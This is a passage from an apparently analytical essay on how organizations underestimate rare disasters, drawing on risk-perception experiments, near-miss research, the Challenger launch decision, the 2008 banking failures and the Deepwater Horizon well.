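| 10% chance of losing 32 points, or a certain loss of 3 | 36% | 72% |
| 10% chance of 32 points, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of 32 points, or 25% chance of 3 | 64% | 12% |

The choice between losses most resembles a safety decision. The certain loss of 3 points is like the cost of a precaution, and the 10 percent chance of losing 32 is like the accident it prevents. The precaution is slightly better, since the gamble loses 3.2 points on average. Most students who read the odds chose the precaution, while most who had only their own experience chose the gamble. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, always in the direction Hertwig and colleagues expected if experience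 makes people give rare events too little weight. The difference was statistically significant in five of the six.

The students underestimated rare outcomes largely because they stopped looking early. The median student clicked 15 times per problem, or about seven times per button, and 78 percent saw the rare outcome less often than its true probability predicted. Small samples tend to have this effect. If 1,000 people each draw 20 times from a gamble with a 10 percent outcome, about 392 will see it once or never, and only about 323 will see it more than the expected two times. The outcomes students happened to see strongly affected their choices. In the problem about losses, all 12 students who had seen the large loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

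Students also gave more weight to recent draws than to early ones. The second half of a student's sample predicted 75 percent of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59 percent. A rare event is unlikely to be among the last few draws, so this habit would lead people to neglect it even after a long series.

Craig Fox and Liat Hadar argued in 2006 that the groups differed because of sampling error. On this view, the students sensibly weighed what they saw, but it was unrepresentative. Barron and Ursino argued in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (2013) that people underweight rare events by more than sampling error explains. If small samples are the only problem, a company could correct its estimates by studying accidents at other companies, but the extra cases may help less if people also discount what they have seen.

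Small samples alone would be enough to make people underestimate real disasters. Hertwig and colleagues counted any event with a probability of 20 percent or less as rare, but real disasters can be much less likely than that. Someone who clicked 15 times on a button with a one in a thousand chance of disaster each time would have a 98.5 percent chance of never seeing one.

Decisions from description can err in the other direction. These experiments suggest that managers who have a written estimate of a small risk, and take it seriously, may give the risk too much weight. So disaster myopia is most likely where nobody has made such an estimate, or where the estimate is based on the same short record as everyone's impressions.

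### Near misses

A firm that has never had a disaster can still study its near misses, the times when only luck prevented one. Near misses are usually much more common than disasters, so they could supply the information that a clean record lacks, but only if someone sees them as bad news.

In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions had led to a success, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager who had a near miss about as highly as the one who had succeeded, and rated both significantly higher than the one who had failed. An organization that judges its managers this way will reward lucky managers as well as careful ones.

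Another set of studies tested what people do after a near miss. In one of them, Dillon and Tinsley paid students to make daily operating decisions in a simulation where a vehicle's wheels could be damaged. Everyone saw data on past failures, but one group also read a paragraph about near misses. Across these studies, people who had information about near misses chose the riskier option more often than people who didn't.

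Dillon and Tinsley found that people who made that choice felt safer but didn't necessarily lower their estimate of the probability of failure. Ordinary learning may therefore not explain the choice, although an operation that keeps surviving trouble may really be safer than it looked. This differs from disaster myopia as Guttentag and Herring defined it, since a manager could know the correct odds and still take too much risk. Correcting the odds in a risk report may not change the behavior of someone who already believes the right figure and isn't frightened by it.

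The result also appeared outside space missions and among people other than students. Newswise's *Disaster Near Misses Can Produce Sense of Security* reports that Dillon, Tinsley and others later studied floods and hurricanes and found that both professional risk experts and members of the public took fewer precautions after a near miss. But these studies come from overlapping teams, so they are weaker support than replications by unconnected researchers would be.

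Near misses can also make people more careful. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that the effect depends on how people interpret the near miss. People who saw it as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger next time and took more risk, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating before a hurricane, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and handling risk in deep-water oil drilling.

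Dillon's *Close encounters* calls reassuring near misses "resilient" and alarming ones "vulnerable". If a hurricane weakens just before it reaches a city, a resident may conclude that the city can cope with hurricanes. If the hurricane instead flattens the next street, the same resident is more likely to board up the windows next time. The paper also cites a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter of South Carolina residents in 1996. Many had evacuated for Hurricane Bertha, which hit North Carolina instead, but this did little to stop them from evacuating for Hurricane Fran later that year.

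Companies can use this finding when they choose how to describe an incident. Reporting that "only the backup was left" rather than "the backup worked" may lead to different decisions about the same event.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. The cause was in its solid rocket boosters, which Morton Thiokol built in segments. Rubber rings called O-rings sealed the joints between segments to keep hot gas from escaping.

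Hot gas had damaged O-rings on shuttle flights before *Challenger*'s last. Retro Report's *Lessons from the Challenger Tragedy* recounts that each time, a secondary ring held and NASA waived its own requirements for the rings instead of grounding the shuttle to redesign the joint. In Dillon's terms, these flights were resilient near misses. *Challenger*'s last flight was the shuttle program's 25th. By the 3/n rule, 24 safe returns could not have ruled out a loss rate of one flight in nine, even if the rings had come back undamaged.

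The sociologist Diane Vaughan expected to find that NASA's managers had knowingly broken rules to keep to a schedule. She called this explanation the "amoral calculator" model, in which people weigh the gain from a violation against the likely penalty and break the rule if the gain is larger. She rejected the model after drawing on an archive of more than 200,000 documents to reconstruct the history of decisions about the boosters from 1977 onward. Vaughan (1998) explains in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations* that the managers had followed NASA's rules and that nobody had intended any harm.

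Vaughan found a process she called the normalization of deviance. When a booster came back with unexpected damage, the engineers and managers responsible for it first treated the damage as an increased risk. They then ran tests and calculations, found and fixed a local cause, and officially classified the boosters as an "Acceptable Risk". When damage appeared again, sometimes after several flights without any, they compared it with what they had already accepted, so slightly worse damage seemed like a small change. Vaughan argued that if all the damage had appeared at once, it might have shaken their belief that the boosters were safe enough. Instead, it came in small steps, and over several years the team learned to "carry on as if nothing were wrong".

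Production pressure also affected the team, though less crudely than in the usual story. NASA had won approval for the shuttle by promising Congress routine flights that would largely pay for themselves. The engineers knew they didn't fully understand why the joints behaved as they did, but finding out would have meant halting flights for a long time. They also took comfort from having followed every procedure.

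People outside the team had little chance of noticing the problem. NASA held formal reviews before each launch, in which outsiders tried to find flaws in the engineering. It also had safety panels inside and outside the agency. But the shuttle had 60 million parts, and the reviewers depended on each team for the facts about its own. Vaughan called this "structural secrecy", because the organization's size and division of labor hid the problem without anyone concealing it. An inspector who sees only the conclusions of a company's own engineers would have the same weakness.

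On the night before Challenger's launch, with unusual cold in the forecast, 34 people at three sites discussed the boosters by telephone. Thiokol's engineers advised against launching below 53°F, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*. NASA managers challenged them harshly and pointed to errors in their hastily prepared charts. Thiokol's managers then left the line to confer, overruled their engineers, and came back and recommended launching. The people at the other sites didn't know that the engineers still objected, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

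After the Challenger accident, two investigators who weren't engineers compared temperature with booster damage across all the launches and found a clear relationship. The data had been available the night before the launch, but nobody had made that comparison. According to Vaughan, all but one of the Thiokol engineers left that night's call expecting more damage to the boosters but no catastrophe.

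Diane Vaughan's conclusion that the Challenger launch was a mistake and not misconduct fits the years before 1986 better than the night before the launch. That night, people with relevant expertise advised against launching, and managers with a schedule to keep overruled them. Even so, the managers don't seem to have believed they were trading seven lives for an on-time launch.

Larger fines can deter a firm that knows p and compares it with G/L, but they have much less effect on people who have redefined each warning as normal and so think p is close to zero. Vaughan therefore wanted regulators to focus more on how organizations form their judgments and less on punishing individuals afterwards. Writers on AI have since applied her term to lapses by developers.

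Organizations do sometimes weigh the risks deliberately. Vaughan herself cites the Ford Pinto, whose makers compared in writing the cost of a redesign with the cost of the deaths it would prevent. But she also cites a review of 17 cases of misconduct in public organizations that found evidence of careful weighing in only two.

### From the laboratory to the organization

A student who loses 32 points in an experiment loses 64 cents. A company facing ruin has much more reason to think carefully, and it can hire engineers, keep records and buy advice. The experiments can't show how much of the bias would remain under those conditions. The studies with NASA staff and risk professionals suggest that expertise doesn't remove it, although the participants answered without colleagues to argue with them.

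*Challenger* shows that an organization with expert staff and several layers of review can still make this kind of error, but one case can't show how common it is. Seventeen years later, NASA lost the shuttle *Columbia* after foam from its fuel tank struck a wing. The official report echoed the findings on *Challenger*, as Columbia Magazine notes, though Vaughan herself had helped the investigators.

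Tinsley, Dillon and their colleague Peter Madsen looked for the pattern more widely, in dozens of companies. They report in *How to Avoid Catastrophe* that several near misses came before every disaster and business crisis they studied, and that managers had ignored or misread most of them. Because the researchers began with the disasters, this doesn't show that ignoring near misses leads to disaster. Companies that never had a disaster may have had and ignored just as many near misses, so someone would have to compare the two groups.

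The same three researchers found that large US airlines do learn from close calls. But Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* warns that these airlines may take some averted collisions as proof that their safety systems work.

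## The 2008 financial crisis

In 2008, several of the largest banks failed or needed public money to survive after US house prices fell and many borrowers stopped paying their mortgages. Banks had better reasons than NASA to notice a growing danger, because their owners' money was at stake and they employed departments to measure risk.

The investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed first. It wrote down its risky mortgage holdings by $1.9 billion in late 2007, and its top four executives got no bonuses that year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wall Street giant gets Fed bailout*. In March 2008 its lenders pulled out and it ran out of cash. The US central bank kept it open until the weekend with a $12.9 billion loan, according to the Federal Reserve's *Bear Stearns, JPMorgan Chase, and Maiden Lane LLC*. By SocketSite's figures, JPMorgan then agreed to buy the firm for about $240 million,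 down from a value of $20.2 billion a year earlier. Employees owned a third of it. JPMorgan later raised its offer fivefold, but shareholders still got only about 6 percent of what their shares had been worth a year before.

Lehman Brothers, a larger investment bank, filed for bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and its shareholders lost everything. The next day the government rescued the insurer AIG and took almost 80 percent of the company. Citigroup lost about $50 billion on complex debt, according to City A.M.'s *Citi tells how it lost $50bn*. The Treasury put about $25 billion into the bank in October, as Elizabeth Warren, who chaired the Congressional Oversight Panel, told a later hearing. In November officials feared that Citigroup would fail anyway, so they added $20 billion and guaranteed some of its assets, according to SIGTARP's official audit of the rescue, *Extraordinary Financial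 Assistance Provided to Citigroup, Inc* (2011).

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to find out what caused the crisis, and it reported in January 2011. Ben Bernanke, who chaired the Federal Reserve, told the commission that 12 of the 13 most important US financial firms had been at risk of failing within a week or two.

### How risky mortgages became triple-A securities

Lenders sold their mortgages to securities firms, which pooled thousands of them and sold investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims came in slices called tranches. Investors in the top slice were paid first, while those at the bottom took the first losses in return for more interest. Rating agencies graded each slice, from triple-A for the safest to lower grades such as BBB.

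Suppose the bottom slice takes any losses up to 3 percent of the pool, and a BBB slice takes the losses between 3 and 5 percent. If a tenth of the loans default and selling the houses recovers half the money owed on them, the pool loses 5 percent. Investors in the higher slices lose nothing, but the BBB slice is worthless.

Few investors wanted the BBB slices, so bankers combined slices from many mortgage pools into a new security, called a collateralized debt obligation (CDO), and cut that into slices as well. The agencies then rated most of the new slices triple-A. As the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The CDO Machine* explains, bankers and agencies reasoned that if one BBB slice failed, another was very unlikely to fail at the same time.

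The top rating depended on that assumption. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB slices, each with a 5 percent chance of becoming worthless, and the CDO's own safest slice loses money only if more than 30 of the BBB slices fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of such a loss is less than one in a trillion. If all 100 fail together or not at all, the chance is one in twenty.

The BBB slices turned out to contain similar loans to similar borrowers, so they failed together when house prices fell across the country. A 5 percent loss on mortgages could therefore cause a total loss on a security with the highest rating. The CDOs' managers, underwriters and raters were best placed to notice this, but they had little reason to look because they all earned fees on the volume sold.

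### Why banks kept the safest slices

The banks' business was selling securities. As a Wall Street saying put it, "We are in the moving business, not the storage business." But the safest CDO slices, called super-senior because they ranked above ordinary triple-A, paid so little interest that they were hard to sell at full price. Citigroup kept most of the ones it made.

Citigroup's CDO desk at first funded some of its super-senior CDO slices by selling short-term debt to outside investors, with a promise that Citigroup would buy the debt back if nobody else would. The bank's treasury department eventually stopped these promises. The desk then took the same risk in another form by keeping more super-senior slices on Citigroup's own books. It could have sold most of these only at a loss, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Madness*.

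Citigroup valued the super-senior slices of its CDOs at more than anyone would pay for them, which made the whole CDO business look profitable. Richard Bookstaber, who had once run risk management there, called this "a hidden subsidy". Regulations also let banks use their own models to decide how much capital to hold against assets they traded. Because super-senior prices hardly moved, Citigroup's models put the requirement at practically zero. Citigroup also bought insurance on many of the slices from companies that would be in trouble if the slices failed.

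Greenspan had trusted lenders to know their own risks better than any supervisor could. But regulators later found that the size and nature of Citigroup's CDO holdings had surprised many of its senior managers and directors. According to a 2010 letter from the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the bank told investors in the autumn of 2007 that it had $13 billion of exposure to subprime mortgages (loans to people with poor credit), while figures shown to its board came to $55 billion.

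Charles Prince, Citigroup's chief executive until November 2007, said that if someone had told him about $40 billion of triple-A debt on a $2 trillion balance sheet, it "would not in any way have excited my attention", according to HousingWire. Murray Barnes, a former risk manager at the bank, testified in 2010 that people widely considered the risk of loss extremely remote. Both men had reason to stress how unforeseeable the losses were. But they would have gained nothing by hiding the danger of $40 billion of debt from themselves, so they more likely failed to see it than gambled deliberately.

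### How borrowing turned losses into failures

Banks invest mostly borrowed money. Suppose a firm owns $100 billion in assets, with $3 billion from its shareholders and $97 billion from lenders. If the assets rise by 1 percent, the shareholders make 33 percent, but a 3 percent fall leaves them with nothing.

By one measure, Bear Stearns had $38 of assets for every $1 of equity, according to a 2010 hearing of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission. A 2.6 percent fall in the value of those assets would have wiped out the equity. The commission also found that Bear sold assets at the end of each quarter, when outsiders could check its leverage, and bought them back afterwards.

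Much of Bear Stearns's borrowing came due every morning. In a repurchase agreement, or repo, a firm sells a bond for cash and agrees to buy it back for slightly more, often the next day. Overnight loans are cheap, but the lender can refuse to renew them. If lenders pulled $20 billion from a firm with $3 billion of equity, it would have to sell assets quickly to repay them. If those assets sold for 15 percent less than their recorded value, the firm would lose about $3.5 billion and be bankrupt, even if the same assets would have paid out in full over ten years. The sales would also push down the price of similar assets at other firms, whose lenders would then start to worry.

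Lenders pulled out even though they held the bond as security. William Dudley of the New York Fed told the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission that at the first sign of trouble these lenders "tend to run rather than take the collateral". Many were money market funds, which could end up with long-term bonds that they couldn't legally own.

Lehman had the same weakness, and it also held a lot of real estate that was hard to value. If the real estate was worth half of what Lehman claimed, Lehman had no equity left, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission's *The Bankruptcy of Lehman*. When the Commission asked JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, whether Lehman had been solvent, he replied, "I still could not answer that question."

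### Warnings inside the firms

AIG sold credit default swaps, collecting regular premiums in return for a promise to cover losses on CDO slices. In 2005 Gene Park, an executive at the AIG unit that sold them, asked a colleague to check how many of the underlying mortgages were risky, and the share was far higher than the unit's consultant had said. Park also had a friend who got a loan for a new home despite having lost his job. He concluded that the swaps were "horrendous business" and that AIG should stop selling them.

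By February 2006 Park and others had persuaded the unit's head, Joseph Cassano, to stop insuring subprime mortgage debt. LeCun expects AI companies to stop when they see a danger, and the unit appears to have done much the same two and a half years before AIG collapsed. But it kept completing deals already under way, including one on a CDO made up almost entirely of subprime debt. The swaps it had already sold ran for years, and AIG hedged almost none of them. Park said he and most of his colleagues didn't know the contracts could require AIG to hand over cash as soon as the insured debt fell in price. They were worried about defaults, which take longer. Cassano said he did know about the cash requirement. Those demands for cash helped bring AIG down in September 2008.

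Anton Valukas, the examiner in Lehman's bankruptcy, told the House Financial Services Committee in 2010 that Lehman's managers had overruled their own risk staff on several investments. The largest was the purchase of Archstone, a company that owned apartment buildings. Lehman persistently exceeded its own risk limits in the second half of 2007 and ended the breach by raising them. NASA's waivers for the shuttle's seals had a similar effect. Valukas considered Lehman's decisions flawed but thought it had made them "in the expectation of profit, not loss".

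At Citigroup, Richard Bowen, the chief underwriter for consumer loans, found that 60 percent of the mortgages he surveyed failed to meet the bank's own standards. According to CJR, an executive above him was approving loans that his underwriters had rejected. In *Testimony of Richard M. Bowen, III* (2010), Bowen wrote that he had warned management many times from 2006 onward. On November 3, 2007, the day before chief executive Charles Prince resigned, Bowen emailed Robert Rubin, a senior director and former Treasury secretary, about large losses that the bank might not have recognized.

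The Commission looked for warnings at firms that had got into trouble, and big companies also ignore many warnings that prove wrong. These cases therefore can't show how often an ignored warning leads to disaster. They do show that these firms failed to change course in time even though their survival was at stake and someone had said so.

### Prince and the music

In July 2007 Prince told a reporter that things would get complicated when the music stopped. Until then, he said, "you've got to get up and dance." The Independent later suggested that no other quote captured the crisis so well. Naked Capitalism's *Citigroup's Chuck Prince confirms that risky behavior drives out prudent* (2010) makes clear that he meant loans to private-equity firms for buying companies, not mortgages. Bill Thomas, the Commission's vice-chairman, compared Prince to "a lemming" when he tried to explain himself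 to the Commission in April 2010.

Prince argued that a bank could not leave the business on its own because its bankers would leave for a rival. He also told the Commission that he had suggested regulators tighten lending standards for everyone. If he did, he wanted the kind of binding rule that would have helped both firms in the earlier example at a 15 percent risk.

It was also a convenient claim for a failed chief executive to make, and some firms did stop. PIMCO, a large investment fund, had one of the country's biggest CDO businesses and announced that it would manage no new deals, partly because the mortgages were getting worse. Scott Simon, one of its managing directors, said the firm would not damage its reputation to earn fees. An executive at a rival, Maxim Group, called that reasoning "a cop-out". Two of Maxim's eight mortgage CDOs later missed interest payments, and the other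 six were downgraded to junk.

Self-interest did make PIMCO careful. But PIMCO could rely on its other funds, while a bank that gave up a whole line of lending might have struggled to re-enter it. Neither PIMCO's restraint nor AIG's did much to protect anyone else. The market continued without PIMCO, and when AIG prepared to withdraw, a banker told Park that others were ready to take its place.

### Haldane on stress tests

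Banks tried to anticipate disasters with stress tests, which estimate what a bank would lose if, for example, the economy shrank and house prices fell. In *Why Banks Failed the Stress Test* (2009), Haldane, the Bank of England's director for financial stability, asked why these tests had given so little warning. He blamed disaster myopia (the tendency to underestimate the risk of rare disasters), the difficulty of tracing losses from one bank to the next, and bad incentives.

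The myopia came partly from the data. Many banks based their models on figures from roughly 1998 to 2007, which Haldane called the "Golden Decade". Since 1857, British economic growth had varied about four times as much as it did in that decade, and inflation about seven times as much. British regulators required banks to simulate a one-in-25-year shock. In 2007, a bank that looked back over the previous 25 years would have found that the economy shrank by 1.4 percent in the worst year. Over the whole record, the average one-in-25-year result was a fall of 3.8 percent.

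Even a 25-year record is too short for this purpose, because a one-in-25-year shock has a 36 percent chance of not appearing in it. A bank whose record lacks such a shock will underestimate the worst one it needs to survive.

Haldane then calculated how this would affect the price of put options on shares, a kind of insurance that pays out if share prices fall below an agreed level. He supposed that a seller in mid-2007 based prices on the Golden Decade, while the true odds matched a record more than three centuries long. Insurance against any fall from the current level would have been about 45 percent too cheap, and insurance against a fall of more than half would have been nearly 90 percent too cheap.

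Someone selling insurance against a large fall in share prices would have looked very profitable until the fall came. Haldane calculated that someone who sold five-year insurance in June 2007 against a fall of more than 40 percent in British shares would have faced a loss of roughly 60 times the premium by February 2009. He said insurers had made essentially the same trades, and that AIG had so far lost more than $60 billion on credit default swaps alone.

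The banks' own models were clearly wrong. In August 2007 the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said that markets had moved by 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If daily losses follow a normal distribution, as simple models assume, even a 7.26-standard-deviation loss should occur about once in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe. Haldane's examples are less conclusive. He called them illustrative, and a banker in 2007 could reasonably have said that a record including the South Sea Bubble of 1720 may exaggerate the dangers of a modern economy.

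The banks' models also tended to treat each bank in isolation. When Haldane measured the risk to large British banks assuming that other banks were in trouble too, the typical estimate rose by about 40 percent.

Better data would not have given bank staff a reason to test for severe shocks. A few years before the crisis, the Bank of England and Britain's financial regulator held a series of seminars on stress testing. At the first one, officials asked the banks what shocks they tested for, and the banks described very mild ones. When the officials asked why, one banker said that nobody had any incentive to run a severe test and show it to management, and the other bankers stared at their shoes. The banker's reasoning was that if a shock that bad arrived, the staff involved would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs anyway, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank.

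Haldane thought events had proved the banker right on both points. This was one remark by an unnamed person, remembered years later by an official who wanted regulators to have a bigger role in stress tests. But Haldane had other evidence. When officials later asked banks to run a common scenario like the crisis then under way, some replied that they did such exercises only once a year to satisfy regulators, so it would take months, which is too long for a test to help anyone manage risk.

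He also criticized the regulators. The tests they required before the crisis had relied too heavily on the same calm decade, so an outside inspector could have made the same mistake as the banks.

### The dissents

Six of the Commission's ten members, all appointed by Democrats, endorsed its main report. They concluded that the crisis was avoidable and blamed weak regulation, heavy borrowing, and failures of governance and risk management at large firms. The four appointed by Republicans disagreed with them and with each other.

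Bill Thomas, Keith Hennessey and Douglas Holtz-Eakin named ten causes in their joint dissent, *Causes of the Financial and Economic Crisis*. They started with a worldwide credit bubble, which made borrowing cheap and inflated house prices in several countries. Thomas (2011), in *Statement of Bill Thomas*, argued that no single type of firm or gap in US regulation could be the main cause, because banks, insurers, hedge funds and pension funds all failed, under different rules and on two continents. Holtz-Eakin (2011), in *The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission*, added that Britain had one integrated regulator and still had to bail out a bank.

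This is a good argument against blaming a few greedy firms. It is a weaker argument against the idea that firms misjudged their risks, because cheap credit explains why there was so much money to lend but not why so many managers bet their companies on the same market. The three dissenters included two failures by managers in their list of ten causes. Managers had built up enormous holdings that would all lose value if house prices fell, some knowingly and some through inattention. They had also kept too little capital and relied on overnight loans.

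Peter Wallison, the fourth Republican appointee, argued in his *Dissenting Statement* (2011) that the crisis would not have happened without US housing policy. He said the policy pushed lenders to lower their standards until 27 million mortgages, half of the national total, were subprime or otherwise risky. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, replied that commercial property had a similar bubble, that countries without such policies had crises too, and that the government's share of the mortgage market shrank during the boom. Even if Wallison was right about where the bad loans came from, housing policy did not force Citigroup to keep the super-senior slices.

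Wallison also dismissed talk of poor risk management as a "hindsight narrative". He wrote that almost everyone had failed to foresee the crisis, and that it wasn't clear that any of the hundreds of experts the Commission interviewed had bet money on it. But several had bet heavily on a mortgage collapse. Michael Burry, a hedge fund manager, bought credit default swaps on billions of dollars of mortgage securities and on the debt of companies such as AIG. James Grant wrote in his financial newsletter that even a small fall in national house prices would cause losses on triple-A CDO slices. Few of these people predicted the full panic of 2008, but they saw the weakness in mortgage securities that the banks missed.

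### Did the banks expect a bailout?

Haldane's banker raised the most serious objection to using the crisis as evidence of how firms act when their survival is at stake. If banks expected the government to save them, they never truly faced ruin. The crisis would then show the effects of moral hazard, and we could learn little from it about industries that nobody would rescue.

The shareholders' losses count against the simplest form of this objection, because owners who had counted on being rescued themselves would have been badly mistaken. Lehman's owners lost everything, Bear's lost about 94 percent in a year, and AIG's had to give up most of their company. According to Haldane, bank shares in general had fallen almost 60 percent by February 2009, despite government support for the industry.

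However, a rescue usually protects lenders, which can encourage risk-taking even if the owners lose everything. Suppose a bank has $5 billion of equity, $95 billion of debt, and a 5 percent chance each year of a failure that would cost its lenders $19 billion. Lenders who expected to bear that loss would charge about $1 billion a year in extra interest. If they expected a rescue instead, they would charge nothing extra, and the shareholders could keep that $1 billion, a fifth of their equity, every year until the bank failed.

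Some lenders probably did expect a rescue, as the cheap loans to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac suggest, and Holtz-Eakin pointed out that governments around the world treated certain banks as too big to fail. But lenders who were sure of a rescue would have had no reason to pull their money from Bear Stearns in March 2008. Wallison argued that the expectation of help for all large firms began with Bear's rescue, and by then the banks already owned the bad securities. Investment banks such as Bear and Lehman also had few insured deposits, yet they borrowed as aggressively as anyone.

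Nobody can test how much the safety net mattered by rerunning the boom without it. It probably made borrowing cheaper and lenders less inclined to ask questions. It does much less to explain why Citigroup's senior managers didn't know what the bank owned, or why AIG sold insurance at a price its own staff thought too low.

### Which of the four conditions failed

The clearest failure was misjudging the odds. A firm with limited liability may take a risk that is good for its owners and bad for everyone else, but Citigroup's super-senior slices were bad for its owners too, earning the bank a small annual fee and costing it tens of billions of dollars. Guttentag and Herring warned that a heavy loss doesn't prove a bet was foolish, but this bet relied on house prices not falling nationwide, and outsiders had worked out what would happen if they did, using less information than Citigroup had.

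The people making the decisions also bore too little of the loss. Citigroup's traders got credit at bonus time for the interest on securities waiting to go into CDOs, while the bank took the losses. The bank had a policy for taking back pay but never used it. This helped the bad estimates survive, because the staff who could have corrected them had nothing to gain by trying. But many people at Bear Stearns lost fortunes, so pay can't explain everything. Researchers have since tested this explanation more directly by studying bankers' pay and their own home purchases.

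The firms could lose everything they had, but that was far less than the harm they could cause. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission recorded that about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure by the time it reported. A bank that knew the true odds would probably have refused the collateralized debt obligations for its own sake, but it might still have borrowed more than was safe for everyone else.

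The pressure from rivals is harder to judge. PIMCO and AIG both showed that a firm could pull out of the mortgage business, so Prince's defense was at best partly true. But pulling out did not protect a firm from everyone else's mistakes. Dimon told the Commission that JPMorgan could have survived the panic, "but it would have been terrible". He said he would have stopped lending and investing, and laid off staff within three weeks.

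## The Deepwater Horizon blowout

On the evening of April 20, 2010, gas from an oil well called Macondo reached the *Deepwater Horizon*, a floating drilling rig about 50 miles off Louisiana, and exploded. Eleven of the 126 people aboard died. The rig burned until it sank on April 22, and oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. The US government estimated the spill at 4.9 million barrels.

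BP, the British oil company that ran the project, had little reason to expect the kind of bailout that banks may have counted on in 2008. By 2018 the disaster had cost it more than $65 billion. The blowout is therefore a better test than the financial crisis of whether the prospect of losses makes a firm careful.

Several official bodies investigated the blowout. The most detailed account of who made which decisions came out of a 2013 trial, at which BP and its contractors blamed one another. Judge Carl Barbier concluded in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, 2014) that BP had been grossly negligent.

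### How an oil well is sealed

Oil and gas lie in rock under great pressure and flow into any hole where the pressure is lower. Drillers hold them back by filling the well with mud, a dense fluid whose weight pushes outward against the rock. If the mud is too light, oil or gas enters the well, which drillers call a kick. If nobody stops the kick, it can become a blowout, an uncontrolled flow that may reach the surface.

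Mud that is too heavy is also dangerous, because it cracks the rock and drains away into the cracks. Federal rules therefore required a safety margin. If the rock would crack under mud weighing 15 pounds per gallon and the margin was half a pound, the driller could use mud no heavier than 14.5 pounds per gallon.

As the hole gets deeper, the crew lines it with steel pipe called casing and pumps cement into the gap between the pipe and the rock. Before an exploration rig leaves, so that another rig can come later to produce the oil, the crew replaces much of the mud with seawater. Seawater is too light to hold back the oil, so the well depends on its cement. If the cement fails while the rig is still there, the crew can close the blowout preventer, a stack of valves and cutting blades on the seafloor.

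### A fragile well, 54 days late

By April 9, 2010, Macondo was 54 days behind schedule and $60 million over budget, according to the court. Each extra day cost BP about $1 million. BP also needed the rig for another well, where it risked losing its lease if drilling didn't begin by May 16.

The rock at Macondo was weak, which left little margin between drilling mud that was too light and mud that was too heavy. In October 2009 the well took a kick while BP was drilling with essentially no margin. After the crew regained control, BP tried to reach firmer rock by drilling another 100 feet without a margin. It acknowledged that this might cause a "potentially uncontrollable" event, but none occurred in those 100 feet.

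On March 8, 2010, the well took another kick, and 33 minutes passed before anyone noticed. The Los Angeles Times' *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012) reports that BP did nothing about the slow response. A BP geologist blamed the kick on a "we can get away with this" attitude and wrote, "I don't see us really learning." This resembles the normalization of deviance that Vaughan found at NASA, except that the geologist described it at the time.

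On April 9 BP drilled a final 100 feet with little or no margin. An expert for the US government called this one of the most dangerous things he had seen in 20 years, and Barbier found that BP had done it for profit. BP then stopped, 1,840 feet short of the planned depth. Its geological coordinator wrote that going further had become "a well integrity and safety issue". BP's staff saw a danger and stopped, as LeCun expects AI companies to do, but only after drilling those last 100 feet had left the hole fragile and full of debris.

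### The casing and the cement

For the last piece of casing, BP could run one continuous pipe from the seafloor to the bottom of the well, or hang a shorter pipe in the lower part and connect it to the top later. BP chose the continuous pipe, which cost less at first. Several parties at the trial said it did so to save money, but Barbier disagreed. He found that BP's engineers had debated the choice thoroughly, that both designs had advantages, and that the one they picked did not contribute to the blowout.

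The engineers also had to decide how many centralizers to use. These devices hold the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement can flow evenly around it. Jesse Gagliano, who designed the cement job for the contractor Halliburton, told BP that his computer model predicted gaps in the cement unless BP used 21. John Guide, who managed the well from Houston, and Greg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, decided to use six. They believed the other 15 were a type that tended to fall off, which could leave the pipe stuck halfway down.

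Guide and Walz weighed a risk, but an email from another BP engineer, Brett Cocales, suggests that people at BP were thinking narrowly. "But, who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine," he wrote, in a line that the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling used to introduce a chapter of its report. Cocales added that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the pipe stuck. Both outcomes were costs to the project. He didn't mention a blowout, and a repair would help only if somebody discovered that the cement had failed. The court found that the missing centralizers did not cause the failure.

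Before pumping cement, the crew had to close a valve near the bottom of the casing so the cement couldn't flow back up. The manufacturer's instructions called for a strong flow of mud and a pressure of 500 to 700 pounds per square inch (psi). BP kept the flow low to protect the rock, and debris blocked the pipe. On the ninth attempt, at 3,142 psi, mud suddenly began to flow. Brian Morel, a BP drilling engineer on the rig, wrote in an email that they had blown something but were "still not sure what".

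The pressure afterwards was oddly low. Bob Kaluza, one of BP's two managers on the rig, later told investigators that he had discussed the low pressure with Guide and that "John said pump cement." BP could have checked the valve by trying to pump mud backwards through it, but did not. Barbier concluded that the valve had never closed and that the casing had broken below it, so most of the cement came out in the wrong place and left oil-bearing rock unsealed. BP maintained that the pipe was intact and that Halliburton's cement was defective.

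Halliburton recommended lightening the cement with nitrogen bubbles and using cement left over from another BP well, which saved BP the cost of buying new cement and disposing of the old. But the leftover cement contained an additive that breaks up bubbles, and Halliburton's own procedures advised against foaming cement that contained it. Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer, ran the stability tests late and did not share all the results. The only result BP received before the blowout was bad or at best inconclusive.

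Morel told Guide that he preferred a larger dose of another additive, "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen." BP pumped the cement without a successful test. Barbier found that the cement was unstable but that this did not cause the blowout, because the cement was in the wrong place, where even perfect cement would have failed.

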